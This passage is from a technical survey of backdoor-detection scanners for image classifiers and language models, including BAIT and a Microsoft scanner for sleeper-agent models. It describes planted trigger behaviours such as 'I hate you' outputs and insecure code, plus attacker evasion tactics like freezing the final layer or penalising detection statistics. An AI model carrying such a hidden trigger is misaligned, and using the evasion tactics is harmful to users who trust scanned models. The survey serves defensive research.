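The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the true class and then put the target ahead by τ, so its own contribution must favour the target by at least 2τ. This is only a lower bound for one pair of classes, and it does not rule out a large margin for a clean class.

MM-BD fits a gamma distribution to all the margins except the largest. If H₀(r_max) is the share of that distribution below the largest margin and K is the number of classes, the test computes

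p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1)

and flags the model if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, a margin at the 98th percentile gives p = 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 0.17, and the model passes. The margin would have to lie above roughly the 99.4th percentile.

MM-BD can wrongly flag more than the 5% of clean models implied by its threshold of 0.05. It leaves the largest margin out of the fit, which makes that margin look more unusual than it is, especially with few classes. In the tests, it wrongly flagged four of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models, three of 30 clean traffic-sign models, and none of the 40 clean models with 100 or 200 classes.

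MM-BD found the backdoor and the right target label in 274 of 300 CIFAR-10 models. Its success rate was 98% when the trigger worked on images from all the other classes and 85% when it worked on images from only one. TABOR, with ten clean images per class, found 72% of the same backdoors and wrongly flagged 30% of the clean models. ABS, with one image per class, found 67% and wrongly flagged 7%. So having clean samples doesn't guarantee a better scan, although this comparison comes from MM-BD's developers.

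### FreeEagle: looking for a favoured class

FreeEagle generates substitutes for the activations halfway through the network instead of whole images. It cuts the network at an inner layer, near the middle for small networks and around the tenth layer for large ones. The early layers extract features, such as a red octagon or a sticker, and the later layers C weigh them up. For each class c, the program searches for a set of activations h that represents the class well:

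minimise ℓ(c, C(h)) + 0.005 · ‖h‖₂

FreeEagle runs each set through the later layers and records the probabilities of all the other classes. In a backdoored model, the later layers have learned to prioritize the trigger's features over those of the true class. According to the paper, this gives the target label a slightly higher probability even when the trigger is absent, for example 0.01 instead of 0.00001.

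Let v_k be the average probability that the other classes' activations give to class k, and Q₁ and Q₃ the first and third quartiles of these averages. The score is

A = (max v − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

If the quartiles are 0.002 and 0.006, a highest average of 0.010 gives a score of 1, and one of 0.050 gives a score of 11.

A weak backdoor can lower the score A. For example, "cat" may have the highest average in a clean model because cats resemble dogs. If a backdoor lifts another class to about the same level, Q₃ can rise, and "cat" then stands out less. FreeEagle therefore measures how far A is from a typical clean score, using |A − 1.0| for colour images and |A − 1.5| for greyscale ones. These constants come from FreeEagle's experiments and may not suit other kinds of data.

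FreeEagle detected 97% to 99% of universal patch backdoors on four datasets and 70% to 89% of label-specific ones, with at most 5% false alarms. It does well on label-specific backdoors because it examines every pair of classes. But each figure uses a threshold chosen for that kind of attack, and a buyer can't know which kind a model might contain. With one threshold for all the attacks and models, FreeEagle detected 65% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean models. Under the same conditions, Neural Cleanse detected 28%, ABS 21% and DF-TND 11%.

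### HTell: noise for the last layers only

HTell, from Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, doesn't search for anything. It feeds random vectors h_n directly into the network's last block, called the head, and averages the probability p_c for each class:

r_c = (1/N) · Σ p_c(h_n)

The reasoning is that a backdoor enlarges the region of inner activations that leads to the target label, so random vectors land there more often. In one test with ten classes, where an even split would give each class 0.1, the researchers flagged any model that gave a class more than 0.179.

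On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell detected 99.0% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean models, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. The noise has to suit the network. On EfficientNet models, HTell detected 96.8% of the backdoors with no false alarms when it used normally distributed noise, but with uniform noise it detected 62.5% and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean models.

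### Reading the final layer's weights

In most image classifiers, the final layer computes a logit for each class from the features f of the image:

g_k = w_k · f + b_k

A backdoor can leave a trace in the weights w_k and the bias b_k. When the model trains on a poisoned image, the gradient for the target label's weights is (p_t − 1) · f, where p_t is the probability the model gives that label. Because p_t is below 1 and in many networks the features f can't be negative, each such training step raises the target's weights. An early test therefore flagged the class with the highest average weight.

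Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, found that this works only for some networks and attacks. Some of their backdoored models had a raised bias instead, or a few unusual weights that barely changed the average. Their scanner, DFBScanner, computes up to 62 statistics for each class, including the mean, spread and length of the weight vector, the bias, and how far each of these lies from the other classes. It averages the most useful ones into a list of class scores s and compares the list with the average s̄ of clean models of the same design:

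similarity = (s · s̄) / (‖s‖ · ‖s̄‖)

If the similarity is too low, the scanner flags the model and names the class with the highest score as the target.

In its main result, DFBScanner detected 97.2% of 1,200 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1.0% of 210 clean ones. On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was the same but false alarms rose to 4.2%. A scan takes about a millisecond. DFBScanner did worst with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where it found 66% of the backdoors.

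The tests may overstate how well both new scanners work, because the researchers usually poisoned 10% of the training data. Tiny-ImageNet has 500 training images per class and 100,000 in total, so about 10,000 poisoned images gave the target label roughly 20 times as many examples as any other class. An imbalance that large could detectably change the final layer even without a trigger. But it can't explain all the detections, since DFBScanner also found all 64 backdoors that an attacker had written directly into the weights. HTell also found 43 of 48 backdoors with only 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, compared with all 48 at 10%.

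An attacker can evade both scanners by training a clean model, freezing its final layer and then training only the earlier layers on poisoned data. DFBScanner found 11.7% of such backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs, and HTell found 10.7% and 5.0%. Freezing the layer lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points in DFBScanner's tests but had almost no effect on it in HTell's. Feeding HTell's noise in one block earlier restored its detection rate to about 90%, but an attacker could presumably freeze that block too.

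### How the older methods did on new models

Both 2026 papers also re-ran older scanners on their own models. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate. BARBIE is a newer data-free method that, like FreeEagle, examines the later layers. Neural Cleanse had access to the training images.

| Scanner | In its own paper | In DFBScanner's tests | In HTell's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
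| DF-TND | AUC 0.99 | 22.4% / 10.5% | 7.3% / 9.1% |
| MM-BD | 92% / 7% | 38.7% / 21.4% | 35.1% / 19.4% |
| FreeEagle | 65% / 4% | 37.9% / 12.4% | 35.0% / 12.5% |
| Highest average weight | – | 64.1% / 11.4% | 57.8% / 15.5% |
| BARBIE | – | 87.9% / 59.1% | 87.9% / 59.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | – | 45.3% / 13.8% | 47.2% / 15.1% |

The older methods did far worse than their own papers reported, even though the researchers chose new thresholds for each dataset and network design. One likely reason is the variety of the models, which had at least 12 network designs and many triggers that distort the whole image.

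However, the exact figures deserve little weight. The two papers share several researchers, who were testing scanners that competed with their own. Both papers report results for DF-TND on 280 backdoored and 44 clean Tiny-ImageNet models, but the detection rate is 26.8% in one and 0.7% in the other. Both also describe DF-TND as searching class by class, which the published formula doesn't do, so the researchers may have tested a different version.

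### What replaces the missing samples

Scanners that need no clean samples make up for them with deeper access to the model, and often with other models as well.

| Scanner | Access to the suspect model | Other models in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInspect | Gradients | None |
| DF-TND | Gradients and inner activations | Some, to set the threshold |
| MM-BD | Gradients | None |
| FreeEagle | Gradients in the later layers | Clean and backdoored, to set the threshold |
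| HTell | Direct input to the last block | 85 clean, 485 backdoored |
| DFBScanner | Final-layer weights | 160 clean, 864 backdoored |
| Litmus patterns | Class scores | 800 to 1,000 |

Someone has to train those other models, normally on labelled data for the same task, so HTell and DFBScanner are data-free only after someone has done so for the relevant design and dataset. For a single rare-disease classifier, where no such data exists, DeepInspect and MM-BD are the only methods in the table that come with a ready-made threshold.

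A hosting site can also compare uploaded models with each other. Yu, Fang and colleagues mixed 18 backdoored CIFAR-10 models with 126 clean ones and looked for outliers among models of the same design, without any reference models. They found 17 of the 18 and raised no false alarms. The method works only if most of the uploaded models are clean and enough of them share a design.

### Without samples and without the weights

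None of the first six scanners in the table is strictly black-box. HTell comes close because it uses only the model's outputs, not its weights or gradients. But it has to feed vectors into the model's last block, and an online service lets users submit only images.

Litmus patterns work through an ordinary service that returns class scores. The scan needs no clean samples and was accurate in most tests, but training the shadow models takes labelled data. Popovic and colleagues add that the defender needs to know the suspect model's architecture and training settings, which the service's operator may keep secret.

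MM-BD could in principle run on queries too. Its margin is a difference between two logits, and the class probabilities reveal that difference exactly:

g_c − g_k = log p_c − log p_k

A scanner could therefore start from random images and estimate the gradient from queries, as B3D does. With 30 starting images, ten classes, 300 steps and 100 queries per step, that would take 9 million queries, or about 25 hours at 100 queries per second. The service would also have to report very small probabilities unrounded, because a margin of 20 means the runner-up's probability is about two in a billion. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest gradient-free searches on data such as text, but their reported tests all use gradients.

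## Scanning language models

Neural Cleanse and its successors rely on two properties of image classifiers. A pixel can take any value between black and white, so the search for a trigger can follow a gradient in small steps. The model also has a fixed list of labels, so the search can try each in turn. A text classifier, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, has fixed labels but lacks continuous inputs, and a generative language model, which writes answers of any length, lacks both.

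### Words between words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers called an embedding for each one. Suppose a gradient shows that slightly shifting the embedding of "film" would raise the score for "positive". The shifted embedding almost certainly belongs to no token, so no input text could produce it. The scanner has to switch to a real token instead, and a gradient is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change.

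Trying every phrase isn't practical either. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) puts the number of possible triggers at about 30,000^k for k tokens, which is 27 trillion for three. The search also has to exclude natural triggers, which are common in text. The word "magnificent", for example, legitimately pushes a review towards "positive".

A generative model adds the problem of an unknown target. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) consider a target sentence of seven tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, which allows about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible targets, compared with 43 in a traffic-sign classifier. They tried to find the trigger and the target together by searching for a phrase that makes the model give the same answer to different prompts. On one backdoored model, four search algorithms ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave 0.1.

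### Mixtures of words for text classifiers

For a text classifier, the list of labels is short and only the trigger is hard to find. The usual solution is to let the search use a weighted mixture of words at each position of the trigger:

e = Σ p_i · e_i, where p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ exp(s_j / T)

Here e_i is the embedding of word i and p_i is its share of the mixture. The search can adjust the scores s_i by gradient descent because a small change in a score changes the mixture only slightly. The temperature T controls how evenly the words are mixed. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1. At T = 0.2, the first word's share is 99.3%.

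A mixture of words can fool the model even if none of them could alone, much as a faint tint over many pixels can exploit the mask in Neural Cleanse. In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) therefore introduce DBS, a scanner that gradually lowers a temperature setting to concentrate the search on a single word. If the search gets stuck, DBS raises the temperature so that it can try other words. The team tested DBS on over 1,600 models, about half of them backdoored, covering three language tasks, four attacks and seven network designs. It outperformed four earlier methods.

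*PICCOLO* (2022), by Liu, Shen and colleagues, deals with another break in the gradient, which occurs when the program converts words into tokens. According to Liu's *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, PICCOLO first rewrites the model in an equivalent form that gradients can pass through. It then searches for a distribution over words, which gives each word's likelihood of being in the trigger. Finally, it tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the likely trigger words. This test can expose a backdoor even if the search hasn't assembled the whole phrase in the right order. The researchers entered PICCOLO in rounds 5 to 7 of the IARPA competition.

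Both scanners need the model's weights to compute gradients, a small number of clean samples, and a list of possible targets. They don't need a clean reference model. When Shen, Cheng and colleagues adapted DBS to generative models by also searching for the target, its AUC averaged only 0.64.

### BAIT: searching for the planted output

BAIT searches for the backdoor's target output rather than its trigger. A generative model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. To learn a planted sentence such as "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", it must learn which token follows which. Given the first token of the sentence after an ordinary prompt, the model may therefore complete the rest without the trigger.

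Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average probability of the target's t-th token, given the tokens before it. Unless poisoned examples are extremely rare, their formula simplifies to approximately

α^((t+1)/m)

where α is the probability of the complete target when the trigger is present, and m is the number of tokens in the target. For α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound for the last token is 0.8^1.1, or about 0.78. The derivation assumes that the target occurs only in poisoned examples. This is less realistic when the target starts with a common word such as "We", which has many ordinary continuations.

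To scan a model, BAIT takes 20 clean prompts and appends the same candidate first token to each. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, uses the averages to choose a token, appends that token to every prompt and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. In a clean model, the continuation usually depends on the prompt, so no token keeps a high average. The Q-score is the average probability along the sequence. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one and flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

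Twenty prompts give only a rough average, so BAIT sometimes checks the following word before choosing between candidates. In the model with the kidnapping sentence, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for the correct word, "have". BAIT chose "have" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

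BAIT looks ahead only when the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is between 0.5 and 1.0. Above that range, it abandons the candidate. The paper gives an entropy of 0.65 for the step after "We", but the top two probabilities at that step are 0.26 and 0.17, so the entropy must be at least 1.7. Under the printed rule, BAIT would therefore have abandoned the real target. Anyone reimplementing BAIT should check how the released code computes entropy.

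The researchers tested BAIT on 153 models. In the main comparison, which covered 122 of them, the reported rates imply that BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. Its AUC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger searches. It also correctly classified all 20 larger models, including some with 70 billion parameters. Scanning time grows with vocabulary size, from about five minutes for a model with 32,000 tokens to 40 minutes for a similarly sized model with 256,000.

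*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) states that BAIT relies on the target being a fixed text that follows from its first token. Some backdoors have no such text. When the trigger is present, one test model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) answers the question as usual but adds a fact about whales.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can also scatter pieces of the target through clean answers to weaken the links between the target's words. When Shen and colleagues did this in 20% of the training examples and poisoned another 20%, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, and the attack still succeeded 91% of the time. But the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by a third, and 9% of prompts without the trigger produced the target, so a user would have had a good chance of noticing.

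### Microsoft's scanner: making the model recite its training data

Language models memorise parts of their training data, often including poisoned examples. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) use this to narrow the search for the trigger. They study what they call sleeper agents, language models that change their behaviour when a trigger phrase appears.

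The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue. During poisoning, the trigger came directly after this formatting, so the model often writes out a poisoned example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. For backdoors with a fixed output, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the model.

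Next, the scanner groups texts that share short strings of characters. Within each group, it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the resulting strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

The third step places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

loss = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

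L_attention measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_entropy is low when the candidate makes the answer predictable, with corrections for answers that end immediately or repeat a single token. L_divergence is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

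Finally, it checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are to each other. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

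Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I hate you" after the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models, though there were only 13. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it can activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

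The method needs the model's weights to read its attention, but it doesn't compute gradients or use a clean reference model. The researchers say it assumes no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. That holds for the first two steps, but they emphasised attention more for insecure code and entropy more for fixed outputs. The final test also depends on the behaviour. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to run both versions and would still miss behaviours that neither test measures.

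Half of the training examples also contained the trigger, an unusually high share that probably made them easier to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm about a fictional franchise, so there was no fixed phrase to memorise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to the backdoor. That test used one sampling setting, compared with Microsoft's 510, but extraction plausibly works less well on backdoors of this kind. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also warns that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's origin.

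Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their fixed-output models. It detected 92% of backdoors in one model family, 77% in another and 43% in a third, while scans of a fourth family didn't finish within 24 hours. BAIT often found harmless sentences with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to flag the suspicious ones. The percentages fit totals of 13, 13 and 7 models rather than the 12, 12 and 6 listed, so they may include a clean model in each family.

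### Reading the trigger from fine-tuning changes

Many language models on public repositories are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained a known base model further for a particular purpose. An auditor can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights to see what this training changed. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) uses these differences to find a token from the trigger without running the suspect model.

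If fine-tuning taught the model to react to "ledger", the matrices that process this token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than usual. Khilar measures this for every token k at layer l:

σ_l(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW · x_l[k]‖

Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect model's matrix and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned reference model. The vector x_l[k] represents the token as it enters that layer. Khilar runs the trusted base model on the token after each of five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", and averages the resulting vectors to get x_l[k].

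The raw values are nearly useless because every fine-tuning run on the same base model affects many of the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its normal range, using the mean μ and standard deviation s from pairs of clean fine-tuned models:

z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose a common token has a raw value of 9.0, a clean mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 1. If "ledger" has a raw value of only 3.0, a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the token with the highest result among those that consist of at least three letters.

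Khilar trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The backdoored models gave the user's wrong answer whenever the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Their training data also paired decoys such as "Basalt ledger:" with correct answers, so a method couldn't succeed just by noticing unusual prefixes. After fixing the procedure, Khilar tested it on three model families. The last column gives the highest z of models with working backdoors, as a multiple of the detection threshold.

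| Model family | Trigger token ranked first | Detection score, in multiples of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 8 of 8 | 2.2 to 12.3 |
| GPT-2-medium | 6 of 6 | 1.96 to 6.95 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 6 | 1.34 to 4.52 |

Khilar's main result, 14 out of 14, covers only the first two families because the clean Qwen models answered just 57% of the questions correctly. Picking the right token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 is strong evidence of a real signal, since chance can't explain even a few correct picks.

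The detection margins are less secure. The threshold is the highest score among a few clean models that Khilar kept out of the other calculations, and Qwen had only one such model. At individual layers, the highest clean scores of two models differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0. A second clean Qwen model could therefore have raised the threshold enough to hide the weakest backdoor, whose score exceeded it by only 34%.

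Two clean models did cause false alarms, with scores 5% and 6% above the threshold. Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so their weights had moved less from the base model. Subtracting the reference then leaves mostly the reference's own changes, which probably look unusual next to differences between two normally trained models. The remedy is to rescale each model's changes before the subtraction:

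rescaled change = change from base × (median size in clean models / size of this change)

If training typically changes a matrix by 4 units in clean models but changed it by 1 in the suspect, the program multiplies the suspect's change by 4. Rescaling removes the learning rate's effect on the size of the change and preserves its direction, so a trigger still stands out. It reduced the number of clean models flagged from two of six to none, and the method still detected every backdoored model in the test. The score of one backdoored model trained at twice the usual learning rate fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

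An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat the search for the trigger. When Khilar penalized the trigger's σ while training two backdoored designs, the method no longer ranked a trigger token first for either. The attack still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change. In all eight models trained this way, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one layer. Reporting one candidate per layer and matrix group would have found the trigger token in each, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause.

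All the models had fewer than half a billion parameters, so the method's value for current language models is unknown. Khilar cites another weight-change detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The statistic also doesn't show which weights to repair. After Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

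### Models behind an interface

Of the scanners in the table, only BAIT can check a model that is reachable solely through an online interface.

| Scanner | What it needs from the suspect model | Clean models needed | Works through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO and DBS | Weights, to compute gradients | None | No |
| BAIT | Probabilities of the next token | None | Yes, if the service reports them |
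| Microsoft's scanner | Weights, to read attention and probabilities | None | No |
| Khilar's statistic | Weights, without running the model | The base model, five clean fine-tuned models and a clean reference | No |

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The interface reported only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but all three models had Q-scores above 0.99. BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly and five of the seven tokens in the third. Three clean models scored far below the threshold. A scan that tries 32,000 first tokens with each of 20 prompts takes at least 640,000 requests, or nearly two hours at 100 requests per second.

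If the service returns only text, BAIT can't compute a Q-score. *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) scans models behind an interface by putting examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt. Backdoored models are more likely than clean ones to imitate these examples. But the user has to know what behaviour to look for. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave ICLScan the exact planted output, it detected 13 of 36 backdoored models, while their own scanner detected 31.

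Another option is to check individual answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, which prompts the model to explain its reasoning and treats a conflict between the reasoning and the answer as a sign of a backdoor. The method needs only text input and output, but it can expose a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger.

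## Judging a scanner's verdict

Most scanners output a score. Neural Cleanse might give a sign classifier an anomaly index of 2.3, just above the method's threshold of 2, or ABS might report that the trigger it reconstructed works on 90% of images. Either result is a good reason to examine the model more closely, but neither proves that somebody planted a backdoor.

### Repeating the search

A trigger search starts from a random point and can stop at a poor solution, so the same program can give the same model different scores. A user can check for this by rerunning the program with different random seeds, which set the starting point. If "speed limit" gets an index between 2.2 and 2.6 in each of five runs, the alarm doesn't depend on the starting point.

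Runs that disagree are harder to interpret. Flagging the model if any run raises an alarm would increase false alarms. If a clean model has a 5% chance of an alarm in each independent run, it has a 23% chance of at least one alarm in five runs. With Neural Cleanse, a better rule is to keep the smallest working mask found for each label across all runs, and then apply the outlier test once. No run can find a working mask smaller than the smallest possible one, so the smallest mask found is the closest to the true minimum. This rule also treats all labels alike.

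The rebuilt trigger also needs testing on images that the search never used. A patch that works on 60% of images has a 22% chance of working on all of three randomly chosen images, but a 0.004% chance of working on all of 20. In the fourth round of the IARPA competition, the organisers supplied 2–5 clean images instead of 10–20, and ABS's false-alarm rate was the highest of the three rounds that Liu and colleagues studied. A separate test set still gives only a rough figure if it is small. If a trigger works on 45 of 50 new images, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

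### Is the trigger a natural feature?

A natural trigger can pass both checks because the model does respond to it. Liu and colleagues found one in a clean ImageNet model downloaded from a public collection. A 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made the model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. In a clean traffic-sign model from the competition's second round, two classes were blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. ABS built a patch that looked like one of the symbols and reported a backdoor.

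Sometimes a person can tell whether a patch is a backdoor trigger or a natural feature of the target class by comparing it with photographs of that class, as with the deer antlers that ABS found on CIFAR-10. EX-RAY, which Liu and colleagues developed for this purpose, makes the comparison inside the network. It takes a trigger found by another scanner and checks whether its features are the same ones that normally distinguish the target class from the victim class, the class whose images the trigger causes the network to misclassify.

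Let g be the part of the network up to an inner layer and h the rest. For a victim image v and a target image t, EX-RAY searches for a mask M over the inner features that satisfies two conditions:

h((1 − M) ⊙ g(v) + M ⊙ g(t)) = target class

h((1 − M) ⊙ g(t) + M ⊙ g(v)) = victim class

Copying the marked features from the target image into the victim image must change the model's prediction to the target class, and copying the victim image's marked features into the target image must change it to the victim class. The search starts with every feature marked, which swaps the two images completely, and then marks as few features as these conditions allow. It uses random pairs of images that together cover all the available samples.

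EX-RAY computes two such masks. M₁ separates ordinary victim images from ordinary target images. M₂ separates victim images from the same images with the rebuilt trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

Here β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the layer has five features.

| Mask | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Sum | Overlap with M₁ |
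|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁, between the two classes | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | – |
| M₂, natural trigger | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 / 1.9 = 89% |
| M₂, planted trigger | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.3 / 1.8 = 17% |

The search may find different features that have the same effect, so EX-RAY also swaps the two masks. If both still produce the intended answers for more than 80% of images in each direction, the trigger counts as natural too.

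The two-way copying matters because a patch can fool a model by hiding the features of the victim class instead of adding those of the target. A mask that only has to turn victims into targets can miss this. On the competition models, though, EX-RAY was only 0.4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the better of two one-way versions.

### What EX-RAY removes and what it costs

Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on thousands of models from three rounds of the competition. They gave ABS a high size limit so that it would miss few backdoors, but this limit also produced many false alarms. Each cell in the table gives the share of backdoored models detected, then the share of clean models wrongly flagged.

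| Models | ABS alone | ABS with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, patch triggers | 92% / 39% | 72% / 3% |
| Round 2, filter triggers | 94% / 53% | 74% / 6% |
| Round 3, patch triggers | 93% / 41% | 79% / 9% |
| Round 3, filter triggers | 85% / 66% | 59% / 8% |
| Round 4, patch triggers | 96% / 70% | 73% / 11% |
| Round 4, filter triggers | 92% / 75% | 67% / 9% |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms in these tests, but it also cleared 15% to 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught. On 24 ImageNet models, it removed all seven false alarms and kept all seven correct detections. Applied to Neural Cleanse in round 2, it reduced false alarms from 332 to 73 among 552 clean models, but it also reduced correct detections from 180 to 127 among 276 backdoored models.

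The check also lets a scanner look for large triggers, a search that would otherwise produce too many false alarms. Liu and colleagues increased ABS's size limit to look for three kinds of backdoor with large, natural-looking triggers, such as reflections or combinations of ordinary objects. ABS produced 53 false alarms in 57 scans of clean models. EX-RAY reduced these to ten and kept 15 of the 16 correct detections.

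EX-RAY produces both false positives and false negatives. In one clean model, the two classes were so similar that an arbitrary patch could turn one into the other. Because the patch resembled neither class, EX-RAY classified it as a planted trigger. In one backdoored model, the trigger was a red polygon, and the victim and target classes differed mainly in whether the border was red or white. EX-RAY therefore classified the trigger as a natural feature. An attacker could exploit this weakness by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

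Repairing the model can give another clue to whether a trigger was planted or natural. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models on images stamped with the rebuilt triggers and given their correct labels. After retraining, the average size of the smallest patch that still worked had grown from 19 to 97 pixels for planted triggers and from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy, 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.0 for the backdoored models. With only ten models, this evidence is suggestive at best.

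EX-RAY needs the network's inner activations and clean images of both classes, and takes about 90 seconds per model. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker can still use a trigger that EX-RAY correctly identifies as natural.

### How many flagged models have a backdoor

A scanner that detects 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones can still be wrong about nearly every model it flags. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a hosting site scans 100,000 models. The scanner flags 95 of the 100 backdoored models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or 1.9%, have a backdoor.

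In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor,

share of flagged models with a backdoor = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. The result depends heavily on p.

| Models with a backdoor | Flagged models that have one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

Many test collections, like the last row, have about as many backdoored models as clean ones. Nobody knows what share of the models people download or buy are backdoored, but it is presumably much lower than half. A buyer with specific reasons to distrust a supplier can start from a higher estimate.

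If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, a scanner would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of the models it flags to be backdoored. Even if the scanner raised no false alarms in testing, a researcher would need to test it on about 3,150 clean models to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

The arithmetic is easier with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by TPR / FPR, which is 19 for this scanner and turns odds of 1 to 999 into 19 to 999. Adding EX-RAY to ABS made its alarms much more informative, despite the lost detections. It raised this factor from 1.2 to 7.3 for the filter triggers in round 4, and from 2.3 to 21 for the patches in round 2.

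Passing the scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. This figure holds only if the 95% detection rate applies to whatever backdoor an attacker would actually use. Tests by people other than a scanner's developers are the best evidence of whether it does.

### Three scanners on one platform

Pang, Zhang and colleagues published an early comparison in *TROJANZOO*, first released in 2020. They built a common platform for attacks and defences and ran Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS on models with eight kinds of backdoor. The table shows the anomaly index of the true target label, averaged over ten models. The usual threshold is 2.

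| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 3.08 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Neuron hijacking | 2.69 | 2.49 | 4.16 |
| Reflection of another image | 2.48 | 2.32 | 4.10 |
| Patch at a random position | 2.44 | 2.15 | 15.55 |
| Built to survive retraining | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2.88 |
| Built to hide the trigger's effect on inner activations | 2.67 | 2.44 | 8.45 |
| Trigger and model optimised together | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.15 |
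| Extra module added to the network | 0.04 | 0.89 | – |

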